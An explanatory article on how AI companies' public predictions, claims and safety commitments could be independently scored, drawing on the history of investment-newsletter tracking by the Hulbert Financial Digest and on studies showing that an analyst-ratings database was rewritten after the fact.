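# Independent scorekeeping of AI developers' public predictions, claims and safety commitments

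## What it means to keep score of AI companies' statements

Keeping score of AI companies' statements means recording what the companies say in public about their technology and later publishing how the statements turned out. These companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT. The scorekeeper, who does the recording and publishing, may be a newspaper, a research institute or an individual. A scorekeeper has to go through a whole list of statements, using a method that somebody else could repeat, whereas a critic can pick a single bad forecast and write about that.

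Other fields have kept this kind of score for decades. The Hulbert Financial Digest began tracking the advice of investment newsletters in 1980. Since 2009, PolitiFact, a nonprofit American fact-checking site, has counted the campaign promises that presidents kept and broke, as its chief correspondent Louis Jacobson explains in the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). AI companies are harder to score because a company often uses one document to forecast the future of the technology, describe what its models do today and promise to behave well.

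### Who relies on the statements

Investors have the most direct need to know whether an AI company's statements are accurate. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is the prospectus an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. On the cover page, Anthropic offers the shares and describes its corporate structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". The same page carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so a buyer who wants to check its statements has to do so some other way.

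Legislators rely on the statements when they accept a promise in place of a law, or until they can pass one. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the American government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In September 2026 six companies signed a new accord with President Trump, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Whether that is a good bargain depends a great deal on whether the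 companies keep their commitments.

AI companies know that their customers care too. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The wider public has no contract with the companies and the fewest means of checking what they say. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that Anthropic told its investors far more about risk than it told everyone else. At the signing of the September accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

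The speakers have shares and products to sell and, in some cases, regulation to head off, and being believed helps with all of it. These motives are a reason to check their statements, but a poor guide to whether the statements are false or which way they lean. Companies can also benefit from stressing risks. About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, by the count in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026), and a company that has warned its investors is better placed if they later sue. For some readers, a warning that a model could help somebody build a weapon also advertises how capable the model is.

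### Predictions, claims and commitments

A prediction is a statement about a future event that the speaker does not fully control. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". Whether this happens depends partly on Anthropic, but also on its rivals, employers, governments and the supply of electricity. A prediction can therefore fail through no fault of the speaker, or succeed by luck. Someone who honestly and accurately gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten of them not to happen. One hit or miss proves very little, so a fair test needs a batch of predictions, preferably with the speaker's confidence in each.

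A claim is a statement about what is already true. In the same prospectus, Nolan reported, Anthropic wrote that its models "write a large and growing share of our code". A scorekeeper doesn't have to wait to check this, but only the company holds the records. Even if the claim is true, it can be unrepresentative, misleading a reader who takes it as typical of the whole. A count of lines gives a throwaway script the same weight as code that the rest of a program depends on, and it leaves out the hours people spend reviewing the result. Test scores have the same weakness, because a company can run a test on several versions of a model, or several times on one version, and publish the best run. That score is real, but the scorekeeper has to find out how the other runs went.

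A commitment is a statement that the speaker will do, or refrain from doing, something within the speaker's power. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that six AI companies had agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Hiring an auditor is within a company's power, so a company without one on January 1 could not easily blame outside circumstances. The same announcement used weaker wording for board review: the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. A company whose committee never meets could still maintain that it had tried.

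In *The Obameter*, its record of Barack Obama's campaign promises, PolitiFact defined a promise as "a guarantee of prospective action that is verifiable" and rated only outcomes. A pledge that Congress blocked counted as broken, because the journalists saw no way to judge whether a politician had tried hard enough. This rule is harsher on a president, who does not control Congress, than on a company that has promised to hire an auditor, which is largely within the company's control.

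Companies can also withdraw a commitment before it falls due. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies doing roughly that. A scorekeeper who checks only a company's current policy on the due date may find that the commitment is no longer there. To avoid this, scorekeepers can save dated copies of each policy and give a separate verdict to commitments that the company withdrew or weakened. The separate verdict is needed because calling these commitments "broken" is unfair to a company that gave notice and good reasons, but leaving them out is unfair to everyone who relied on them.

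PolitiFact's journalists fact-check claims and track promises, but Jacobson mentions predictions among the things politicians say that do not fit a fact-check. A scorekeeper of AI companies can hardly leave predictions out, since so much of what the companies say concerns the future. A statement such as "We will have a model that does this by 2028" is partly a promise to try and partly a prediction that trying will work, so the scorekeeper has to announce in advance which test it will apply.

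### Five steps, and one vague sentence

Scorekeepers collect every statement, define what would count as success, determine the outcome, score it, and compare the result with a baseline. Each of these five steps can go wrong, and a vague statement makes all of them harder. Suppose a chief executive told a conference in the spring of 2025, "By next year, AI will be doing most of an accountant's work."

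Collecting statements is harder than it seems. Suppose the executive also said "perhaps five years" on a podcast and wrote of "an increasing role" in a letter to shareholders, but newspapers repeated the conference line because it was the boldest. A scorekeeper who works from newspapers will record only that line. One real example of the difficulty is the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that logs what it describes as "the loudest public predictions about AI". In September 2026 it listed eleven, of which five had come due, and one of those had come true. That 20% can't serve as an estimate of how often AI leaders are right, because extreme forecasts get the attention and probably fail more often than dull ones.

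A scorekeeper can also err in the company's favour. One who starts in 2027 and searches backwards may miss a failed forecast because the company has taken down the video and nobody mentions it any more. If the forecast had come true, it would be on the company's home page. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members or statements that are still visible after the failures have gone. It can happen without anyone intending it, whereas selective disclosure means deliberately publishing the favourable results and withholding the rest.

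To guard against both, the scorekeeper needs the denominator, the full number of attempts or statements from which the reported successes come. A press release that mentions only five correct forecasts reads the same whether there were six forecasts in total or two hundred. PolitiFact gets its denominator by closing its list of a president's campaign promises on election day. Its journalists recorded 533 from Obama's two campaigns. A closed list becomes dated, however. Jacobson noted that many of Joe Biden's 2020 promises were about Covid, while inflation, which mattered far more by the end of the term, did not come up in that campaign at all.

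Next the scorekeeper has to decide what would make the accountant sentence true, and its wording is mostly too vague to settle this. "Most" of the work could refer to hours, tasks or fees. "Doing" might mean that AI is able to do the work or that firms have actually handed it over, and years can pass between the two. An "accountant" could be a payroll clerk or a bank's auditor. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a similar example from driverless taxis. The question "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no single answer, because a press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger would each count as expansion, and they arrive months apart. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who submit questions to researchers, recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look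 into the future and give a definite answer. The accountant sentence fails this test because even a clairvoyant would need to know what "most" meant.

Even the date is vague, since "by next year" could mean the first day of 2026 or the last. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has a checklist for new questions that requires absolute dates. So the scorekeeper rewrites the prediction to say that by December 31, 2026, American accounting firms will report, in a particular annual survey, that AI does more than half of the work once done by their staff. This version can be checked, but it is not quite what the executive said, and she may fairly object that she had small bookkeeping firms in mind. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting, lists ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about. The best remedy is to ask the speaker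 whether the rewritten version is fair before anyone knows the outcome. If that isn't possible, the scorekeeper should at least publish it before the outcome is known. A scorekeeper who picks the criteria afterwards can choose whichever measure, hours, tasks or fees, gives the desired verdict. Some old forecasts offer no usable criteria at all. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for past long-range forecasts whose accuracy it could check, and decided that doing the assessment itself would take more effort than the results were likely to be worth.

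Resolution means deciding, by the stated criteria, whether a prediction came true or a speaker kept a commitment. In the accountants example, someone has to check the survey, which may not give a clear answer if its organisers changed the question in 2026 or half the firms counted spell-checking as AI. The executive's company may also publish a much higher figure from its own customers, who are the firms that found the product useful enough to buy. If the company then declares the forecast correct, that is self-grading, because the party that made the statement has also resolved it. The Metaculus checklist includes a question on whether the decision rests solely with the site's administrators or an external third party.

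Self-grading has some value. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own predictions and gives its reasons, so readers who disagree can check the grades themselves. Companies' accounts of their own commitments tend to be harder to check. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", and it would be difficult to list a commitment the company was failing to meet under that heading.

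Scoring turns verdicts into something a reader can add up. If the survey puts AI's share of the work at 45%, the executive's forecast is a miss under a strict rule, just as it would be at 5%, which seems wrong. Partial credit helps, and PolitiFact has a middle rating, Compromise, for outcomes that fall well short of a pledge but still achieve something significant. But somebody must then decide how far short is too far. The executive's confidence is also hard to score, because she said "will", which literally means certainty, and few listeners would take it literally. Most real-world forecasts are unclear about both the event and how sure the speaker is, according to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*. Had she said "60% likely", the scorekeeper could have used a measure such as the Brier score, which penalises a confident mistake more heavily than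 a hesitant one. The scorekeeper must also decide how much weight each forecast gets. If the accountant forecast counts for as much as a forecast that next year's model will be faster than this year's, a speaker can improve a bad record by making many safe predictions.

That is why the score needs a baseline, a simple method that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Suppose the survey figure for 2026 is 53%, and the executive was right. If the figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were 20%, 28% and 36%, extending the trend in a straight line would have given 52% for 2026, so her success is no evidence of foresight. If the share had stayed at 5% for years, the same success would be remarkable. A scorekeeper who reports only "correct" does not distinguish between the two cases.

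Comparisons between speakers have the same problem. By PolitiFact's count, Donald Trump broke 53% of his first-term promises, Biden 34% and Obama 23%, but Jacobson cautions against direct comparisons between presidents. They promised different things, some much easier than others, and faced different Congresses. For a company's claim about a new model, the useful baseline is usually how an older or rival model does on the same test under the same conditions. For a commitment, it is what the company would have done anyway, because a company that promises to hire an outside auditor when it already employs one can get a perfect score without changing anything.

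## How investment newsletters were tracked, and what the records showed

An investment newsletter is a periodical, usually monthly, in which an editor tells subscribers what to buy and sell. Each recommendation is in effect a prediction about prices that can soon be checked against actual prices, so newsletters are among the easiest forecasts to score. Metrick (2002), in *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics*, put the number of active American newsletters at more than 500, with about 2 million subscribers.

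Nobody needed a qualification to start an investment newsletter. The Los Angeles Times' *If You Want His Advice* (1998), an interview with the industry's scorekeeper, mentions a well-known newsletter whose editor used astrology to forecast the stock market. Regulators had little power over these editors. According to Time's *Newsletters Let the Subscriber Beware*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in 1985 that the law requiring investment advisers to register did not apply to people who only publish tips.

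In 1979 Mark Hulbert went to an investment conference in New Orleans and heard one newsletter editor after another describe how much money his readers would have made. He told the Los Angeles Times that they "could not all be telling the truth", because they contradicted one another. In 1980 he launched the Hulbert Financial Digest, a monthly newsletter about the performance of other newsletters.

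### The Digest's rules

Hulbert measured what a real subscriber would have earned by following the advice, which can differ a lot from the return the editor calculates. He subscribed anonymously, from different ZIP codes around the country, because an editor who knew which copy was his could have mailed it a few days before everyone else's. The subscriptions cost about $20,000 a year.

The Digest also recorded trades at prices subscribers could actually get. If a share cost $20 when an editor wrote "buy" and $22 by the time the letter reached subscribers, the Digest used $22, even if the editor counted the gain from $20. Hulbert's present firm still works this way, according to Hulbert Ratings' *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records*. If advice arrives before the New York Stock Exchange opens, the firm records the trade at the average of that day's high and low prices. If it arrives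 during trading hours, the firm uses the closing price, and if it arrives later, the average of the next day's high and low. An editor who wants a different price, such as the opening one, has to say so explicitly in the advice.

Hulbert also deducted trading costs, but not taxes. Dealers sell a share for slightly more than they pay for it, so he adjusted each price upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. He then deducted a broker's commission, which he put at 0.75% of each purchase and sale in 1998. At that rate, an editor who replaced the whole portfolio four times a year would have cost subscribers about 6% a year in commissions alone. The firm now uses 0.05% for stocks.

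These rules work well for a letter with a model portfolio, meaning a list of exact holdings that a subscriber can copy. Many letters had none, so where the advice was clear enough, Hulbert built a portfolio from whatever the editor rated most highly. If a letter listed 50 stocks as "buy" and 50 as "hold", he bought the 50 "buys" and sold any that the editor later downgraded. When some editors disputed this, he invited them to state in the newsletter how subscribers should turn the advice into a portfolio, and then followed their instructions. This is a good solution because the editors set the criteria in advance.

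Hulbert didn't track letters whose advice was too unclear even for this. In 1998 he knew of about 500 letters that had paid subscriptions and more than a handful of readers, and he tracked 160 of them. The Digest's averages therefore leave out the vaguest advisers, and there is no way to know how their readers fared.

Many letters had the opposite problem and ran several model portfolios at once, such as one for cautious investors and another for aggressive ones. Hulbert tracked every portfolio but ranked each newsletter on a composite of them, because he didn't want such letters to get "more than one shot at a top ranking". If beating the market in a given year were a coin flip, a letter with one portfolio would have a 12.5% chance of doing it three years in a row, while a letter with seven unrelated portfolios would have a 61% chance that at least one of them did.

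The composite also covers portfolios that the editor has since dropped. According to the guide to Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter*, each newsletter's figure averages all the portfolios that "are, or have been, tracked". The Blue Chip Investor, for example, now has a single listed portfolio, which has gained 9.11% a year since the end of 1990. The letter's official figure is lower, at 8.68%, because it still includes a weaker portfolio that was dropped.

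Finally, Hulbert adjusted for risk. The Prudent Speculator, which he called the top newsletter of the previous 15 years, had earned that rank largely by investing with borrowed money. In the crash of October 1987, he said, its portfolio lost about 60% in one day, and most subscribers would have given up at that point.

Adjusting for risk changes the rankings almost completely. The Los Angeles Times printed the Digest's ten-year figures for the 62 tracked letters that were at least ten years old. The five with the highest returns made 21.2% to 29.7% a year, compared with 18.2% for the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of American shares. But all five scored below 90 on the Digest's risk-adjusted scale, where the market scores 100, and only two of the 62 letters scored above 100.

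### How the editors responded

The one clear improvement Hulbert saw was that advice became less vague. Many editors introduced model portfolios, and he thought they did so at least partly because he was tracking them.

Advertising did not improve, although Hulbert admitted that he had "somewhat naively" expected a performance-monitoring service to curb the wilder claims. Advertisers began to quote him instead. The publisher of Mutual Fund Investing claimed in a headline that Hulbert ranked it number one, then explained in the text below that this meant among the 25 best-known newsletters. Many letters outside that group had done better. Hulbert suspected that the publisher had removed every competitor with a higher score, and he advised readers never to trust anyone's account of their own place in his rankings.

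Hulbert could do little about this beyond publicising it, though occasionally that was enough. The editor Stephen Leeb advertised that his signals could have turned $10,000 into about $43 million over 12 years, which means roughly doubling the money every year. Hulbert pointed out in a magazine column that Leeb had reconstructed this record after the fact. Leeb also managed a mutual fund, which gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) authority over him, and about two years later it charged him with attracting investors under false pretences. He paid a fine without admitting guilt. The SEC would probably have had no case if he had published a newsletter without managing a fund.

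Some publishers went to court, including one whose letter ranked at the bottom of the Digest's ratings, who sued Hulbert for libel and lost in 1985. Small publishers knew that even a successful defense could be ruinously expensive. Reason (1992) described two suits from the previous year. The shoemaker L.A. Gear had sued a trade newsletter for predicting that its earnings would fall, and National Life Insurance had sued the publisher of a newsletter that rated insurers' debts. The first case ended in a settlement and the second was still going on. A lawyer for the newsletter publishers' association said the suits had made small publishers less willing to tackle controversial subjects.

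### Did the newsletters beat the market?

Hulbert estimated in 1998 that about 80% of newsletters do worse than a market index over time. His archive allowed economists to test this more carefully. Graham and Harvey (1994) were the first to do so, in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*. They studied newsletters that advise subscribers how to divide their money between shares and cash, known as market timing. A good market timer moves into shares before prices rise and out before they fall.

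CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, identifies the paper's unnamed data provider as Hulbert's Digest. The data contain about 15,000 recommendations from 237 newsletters between June 1980 and December 1992. The provider logged each newsletter from the day the first copy came in the mail and kept the record when a newsletter closed. Few datasets of the time were as complete, and some later proved less permanent. In one dataset of stock analysts' ratings, for example, past entries had changed.

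Graham and Harvey compared each letter with its own baseline, a fixed mix of shares and cash that anyone could hold without reading a newsletter. Each mix was chosen to have the same volatility (how much returns vary) as the letter. If a letter's returns were half as volatile as the market's, its baseline was roughly half shares and half cash every month. Comparing the letters directly with the stock market would have been unfair, because shares rose by nearly 16% a year over the period. Anyone who kept half their money in cash was bound to lag behind, but also took much less risk.

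After trading costs, 200 of the 237 did worse than their baselines. Graham and Harvey then reversed the adjustment, scaling each letter's bets up or down until they were as volatile as the stock market, and 183 still fell short. An investor who had spread money equally across all the letters would have earned 10.9% a year, about 1.5 percentage points less than the fixed mix with the same volatility. The editors' timing was also poor. In months before the market rose, 58% of the letters tended to increase their shareholdings, but 53% also tended to do so before it fell.

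Graham and Harvey tried a second baseline, a statistical formula that used public figures such as interest rates and dividend yields. Each month it put everything into either shares or cash. Between 1987 and 1992, after the period on which Harvey had first fitted it, the formula beat a fixed mix of equal volatility by 3.7 percentage points a year. Much of that margin came from holding cash during the crash of October 1987. Without that month the margin was 1.1 points, though anybody selling the formula as a newsletter could truthfully have advertised 3.7.

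The editors' forecasts did have one use. When the letters disagreed with each other more than usual, the market tended to become more volatile and trading volume rose.

*Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick, 1998) tested stock picking, which is a different skill from market timing, in 153 newsletters over 17 years. The data included letters that had closed. They left out results from before a letter was tracked, which matters because an editor is more likely to ask for tracking after a good run. For each letter, Metrick compared the recommended stocks with a benchmark of similar stocks. The difference, called the abnormal return, was close to zero on average. Some letters had excellent records, but no more than chance would produce among 153, and the best record was no better than would be expected from the luckiest of 153.

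In a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) reached the same conclusion about the stocks recommended by the newsletters Hulbert followed. They also noticed that editors tended to recommend stocks that had already been doing well.

Some editors may still have been skilled. Metrick later explained that for a typical portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years, the plausible values for the adviser's true advantage span about 12 percentage points a year. The usual statistical tests would probably miss an editor who truly beat the market by three points a year, even though that advantage would leave subscribers with about a third more money after a decade. Metrick concluded that he could make strong statements only about the average of all the letters over the whole period. The audits do rule out the advertisements' suggestion that newsletters in general gave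 useful advice on stocks.

### Luck and survivorship, with numbers

An editor with no skill can have a perfect record by chance. Suppose that a coin flip decides each year whether each of 237 editors beats the market. After one year, about 118 will have beaten it every year so far. After two years about 59 will have, after three about 30, and after five about seven. Those seven can truthfully advertise a perfect five-year record, and a reader can't judge the advertisement without knowing that 237 editors started.

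If newsletters close after trailing the market two years in a row, on average 96 of the 237 coin-flippers will still be publishing at the end of the fifth year, and those 96 will have beaten the market in 69% of their years. A researcher who collected the records of only the newsletters on sale that day would conclude that editors are good at beating the market. The success rate across every year that any of the 237 published is still 50%.

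Real newsletters show a milder version of this pattern. Jaffe and Mahoney found that letters with poor past performance were more likely to go out of business. Many studies of mutual funds at the time made the problem worse by including only funds that had existed for the whole period under study. Graham and Harvey noted that a similar requirement would have left them with 13 of their 237 newsletters.

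Surprisingly, only two of those 13 survivors beat the fixed mix of equal volatility, according to the figures in Graham and Harvey's main table. That is about the same proportion as in the full sample. Evidently a newsletter can stay in business for a long time despite poor results. One of the survivors was the traders' portfolio of the Granville Market Letter, among the best-known newsletters in the country, which lost 5.4% a year over the whole period while the market gained nearly 16%.

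For part of their analysis, Graham and Harvey also used a less strict filter, keeping only letters with more than four years of recommendations. They worried that this would introduce survivorship bias, which would have raised the average return, but the average fell slightly, from 10.9% a year to 10.7%. One likely reason is that the filter removed not only failed letters but also every letter that had entered the data after January 1989, however well it was doing.

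The four-year rule did remove many of the letters with the highest returns and many of those with the lowest. Short records tend to be more extreme because good and bad luck have less time to cancel out. One portfolio in the data lasted two months in early 1986 and shows a return of 52% a year. Another ran for the first half of 1989 and shows a loss of 29% a year. Leaving out the short records would therefore have made little difference to an estimate of how the average newsletter did, but it would have changed a ranking of the best and worst considerably.

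### Does a good record last?

If a newsletter's good record comes from skill, it should keep performing well. The studies differ somewhat on whether this happens, mostly because they measure performance differently.

Jaffe and Mahoney found modest evidence that letters with high raw returns went on to have high raw returns, but the pattern vanished once they compared each letter with an appropriate benchmark. This is what one would expect if, for example, an editor always recommends the shares of small companies, which may do well for several years in a row and make the editor look skilled. Metrick found that buying the picks of past winners brought no abnormal profit. In the published version of the study, Metrick (1999) also reported no sign of "hot hands", meaning short-run winning streaks.

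Graham and Harvey found considerable persistence in performance from one four-year period to the next, but it came almost entirely from letters that kept doing badly. Only 3 of 46 cases were above the baseline in both periods. They warned that the persistence could be partly an illusion, since a letter had to survive for eight years to enter the comparison. From one year to the next, a newsletter that had beaten the market after adjusting for risk had a 37% chance of doing so again, while one that had failed to had a 68% chance of failing again.

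The letters fell short in about two-thirds of all the years in the table, so a 68% chance of failing is roughly what one would predict for any newsletter without looking at its history. The chance of a good year rose only slightly after one good year, from 32% to 37%. After two good years in a row, it rose to 48%. That is well above the overall rate of one-third, though Graham and Harvey considered it unimpressive because it is below half.

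So longer streaks may have some predictive value. *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) extended the work to 326 sets of recommendations from 1983 to 1995. As a group, the letters again showed no special knowledge of where the market was going, but those on a hot streak "may provide valuable information about future returns". This doesn't directly contradict Metrick, who studied stock-picking. It is also weak evidence, because there were very few long streaks. In the earlier data, only 11 cases of four good years in a row had a fifth year to check, and six of the 11 succeeded again. After 36 years, Hulbert similarly thought that short-term results were noise but that long-term results had some predictive value, particularly when adjusted for risk.

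### One adviser, seven records

There were fewer than 237 newsletters. In the published version of their study, Graham and Harvey (1996) call the same 237 items "strategies", since one newsletter could supply several. The 13 that lasted the whole period came from nine publications. Seven of the 237 came from the editor Bob Nurock, and they are a good reason for Hulbert's composite rule. Four of them followed two market signals, called TMI and Elves, each with and without short selling (a way of betting that prices will fall).

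| Nurock's portfolio | Period | Return per year after costs | Compared with a fixed mix of equal volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMI, no short selling | June 1980 – Aug 1990 | 22.5% | +8.5 points |
| TMI, with short selling | June 1980 – Aug 1990 | 19.9% | +5.1 points |
| Model portfolio | Dec 1983 – Dec 1992 | 10.9% | −1.0 points |
| Index fund | Jan 1989 – Dec 1992 | 8.9% | −4.4 points |
| Sector funds | Dec 1988 – May 1992 | 6.2% | −5.2 points |
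| Elves, no short selling | Dec 1988 – Oct 1992 | 4.8% | −8.9 points |
| Elves, with short selling | Dec 1988 – Oct 1992 | −11.8% | −28.8 points |

The first row is one of the best long records in the study. A return of 22.5% a year turns $10,000 into about $76,000 in ten years, and a margin of 8.5 points over the baseline for that long is hard to attribute to luck. But a subscriber impressed by this record in 1989 had to choose which of Nurock's portfolios to follow, and all five that started after 1980 did worse than their baselines. The data for the two portfolios that did well stop in August 1990.

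The simple average of the seven portfolios is about 8.8% a year. This is crude because the portfolios ran over different periods, and the market did better in some than in others. It is still a fairer summary of the results of following Nurock than either 22.5% or −11.8%, though both figures are accurate. The same problem arises when an AI company's chief executive, chief scientist and head of policy each predict a different date for the same breakthrough. One of them will probably be close, and the company can then quote that prediction.

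### The Digest closes, and newsletters start to pay

Subscriptions from investors funded the Digest for its first 36 years. Hulbert sold it in 2002 to the financial news company MarketWatch, which Dow Jones later bought, and the owners closed it at the end of January 2016. According to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*, Hulbert said that Dow Jones "didn't see HFD as a profitable business". The work was expensive. Hulbert and four analysts subscribed to letters anonymously and recorded telephone updates. In the final issue, he reported that fewer than 10% of the advisers with complete data had beaten the market since 1980.

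Hulbert then founded a company, Hulbert Ratings, to continue the records. It charges newsletters a flat fee to be in the rankings. The method of calculation is the same as before, and every newsletter pays the same amount, so Hulbert has no reason to favor a bigger customer. He does now depend on the people he scores, a conflict of interest also found in other kinds of auditing. Even if the fee doesn't affect his calculations, it affects which newsletters are ranked. Editors used to have no say in whether Hulbert tracked their newsletters, but an editor with an embarrassing record can now keep it out of the rankings by not paying.

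The rankings for January 2026 look very much as if this has happened. Hulbert Ratings lists 13 newsletters, compared with 160 in 1998, and seven of the 13 have beaten the market since tracking began, before adjusting for risk. That is 54%, whereas Hulbert had previously put the industry's long-run figure at 20% or lower. All seven are among the eight letters that Hulbert has tracked since before 2000. By 2016 the editors of those older letters had at least 16 years of results to look at when deciding whether the fee was worth paying.

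Four other newsletters joined after the fee came in, and their editors could not know how their Hulbert records would turn out. All four are behind the market. The sample is very small, and American shares have risen so fast in recent years that most advisers would have struggled to keep up. Still, these results are much closer to what Hulbert found when he chose the newsletters himself.

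## How a database of analysts' stock ratings changed after the fact

Hulbert logged each newsletter's advice as it arrived, but economists who study stock analysts seldom have the original reports. Many rely instead on a commercial database, I/B/E/S (the Institutional Brokers Estimate System), which holds ratings from most brokerage firms active in the United States, going back to October 1993. A typical record lists the analyst's name, the firm, the company rated, the date and the rating. Because firms word their ratings differently, I/B/E/S converts each one to a number from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "strong sell".

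Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) found in *Rewriting History* that past ratings often differed between downloads of the same database, although a rating from 1997 should look the same whether it is downloaded in 2002 or 2004. They compared seven copies of the whole database, obtained between 2000 and 2007. They matched each copy with the next by firm, company and date, and ignored anything newer than the earlier copy so that new ratings would not count as changes.

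Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records changed from one copy of the database to the next. Some ratings had a different value, some records had disappeared, some new records had old dates, and some records no longer included the analyst's name.

| Copies compared | Records in earlier copy | Ratings altered | Records deleted | Records added | Names removed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
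| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 2,241 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 179 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 8,973 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,000 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 2,411 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 18,059 | 17.4% |
| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 541 | 21.7% |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 121 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 32 | 1.6% |

The six comparisons add up to 15,828 altered ratings, 131,413 deletions, 74,214 additions and about 23,800 removed names. Many of the additions restored records that had been deleted earlier.

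### Which ratings changed

Random errors would have made studies of analysts less precise without biasing the results. To test whether the errors were random, Ljungqvist and colleagues needed a version of the database they could treat as correct. They started from the 2007 copy, which the vendor had cleaned up, and reversed some changes that brokers had asked for.

Bold ratings, those at least one notch away from the recent average for the same company, were more likely than others to need correcting. They made up 34% to 37% of the faulty records in the six older copies, but 30% to 33% of all records. The difference is modest, but bold ratings matter more than their number suggests, because an analyst who always agrees with everyone else can't build a distinctive record.

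The errors also made analysts' skill look more lasting than it was. A standard test ranks analysts every six months by how share prices moved around their upgrades and downgrades, then measures how far the top fifth outperforms the bottom fifth over the next six months. The average gap over the five days around a rating change was 3.08 percentage points in the 2002 copy and 2.56 in the corrected data for the same period, so the errors had inflated it by about 20%. The 2001 copy overstated the gap by 15% and the 2004 copy by 7.5%. The differences for the 2003 and 2005 copies could have been chance, and the 2000 copy showed no inflation.

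Some persistence remained even in the corrected data. Clients who followed the best analysts could not necessarily have earned these returns, because the five days begin two days before the rating comes out.

Other errors made analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data. So a researcher using the 2004 copy would have underrated the analysts as a group and overrated the consistency of the best ones.

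### Clerical errors and brokers' requests

Thomson Financial, the vendor, disputed the first draft of the study. According to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*, the researchers had to withdraw the draft after Thomson gave them new information. Thomson later investigated and set out its explanation in a confidential report, which the researchers could summarise but not quote.

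Thomson traced most of the deletions and additions to the table that translated each broker's wording into the five-point scale. For example, a broker might change "market perform" to "mkt. performer", and a clerk might type the new wording over the old instead of adding a line. The software could then no longer translate that broker's past "market perform" ratings, so they all dropped out of the next file. In September 2001 one broker lost 1,716 ratings this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, but did not fix the fault until 2007.

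Thomson also accidentally included computer-generated ratings from eight quantitative research groups. It later removed them, which helps explain the large number of deletions between the 2004 and 2005 copies. In 2003, when Thomson revised its list of which analyst covered which company, it mistakenly removed the authors' names from thousands of old ratings.

Clerical error is a believable explanation, partly because the mistakes did not consistently make anyone look better. The faulty records were more optimistic than the corrected data in the first three copies and more pessimistic in the next three.

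Most of the altered ratings, however, arose when some brokers adopted a new rating scale and asked Thomson to convert their entire history to it. Conversion makes a firm's old and new ratings easier to compare, but it puts ratings in the record that investors never saw at the time. Thomson attributed about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 to its own mistakes in carrying out such requests, and the rest to the requests themselves.

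Some brokers also asked Thomson to delete their records. Thomson notified clients when this happened, but the records were still missing from the corrected 2007 copy.

The problem persisted in Thomson's other data after the repairs. *Analysts’ annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* (2021) compared the 2009 and 2015 versions of a related file, which holds analysts' forecasts of company profits. For the same years, the forecasts in the newer version were more accurate and less biased. Anyone who downloaded only the newer version would have thought better of the analysts and seen no sign that the data had changed.

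Ljungqvist and colleagues could detect the changes only because they had copies from earlier years. A scorekeeper therefore has to copy a statement when somebody makes it, and keep that copy even if a cleaner version comes out later.

### What OpenAI left out of its list of changes

AI companies publish many of their commitments on web pages that they can edit at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He added that he was happy overall to see the update.

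Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on selected material. Someone who wanted to misuse a model might fine-tune it on the relevant science, so a test of the unmodified model could underestimate the danger.

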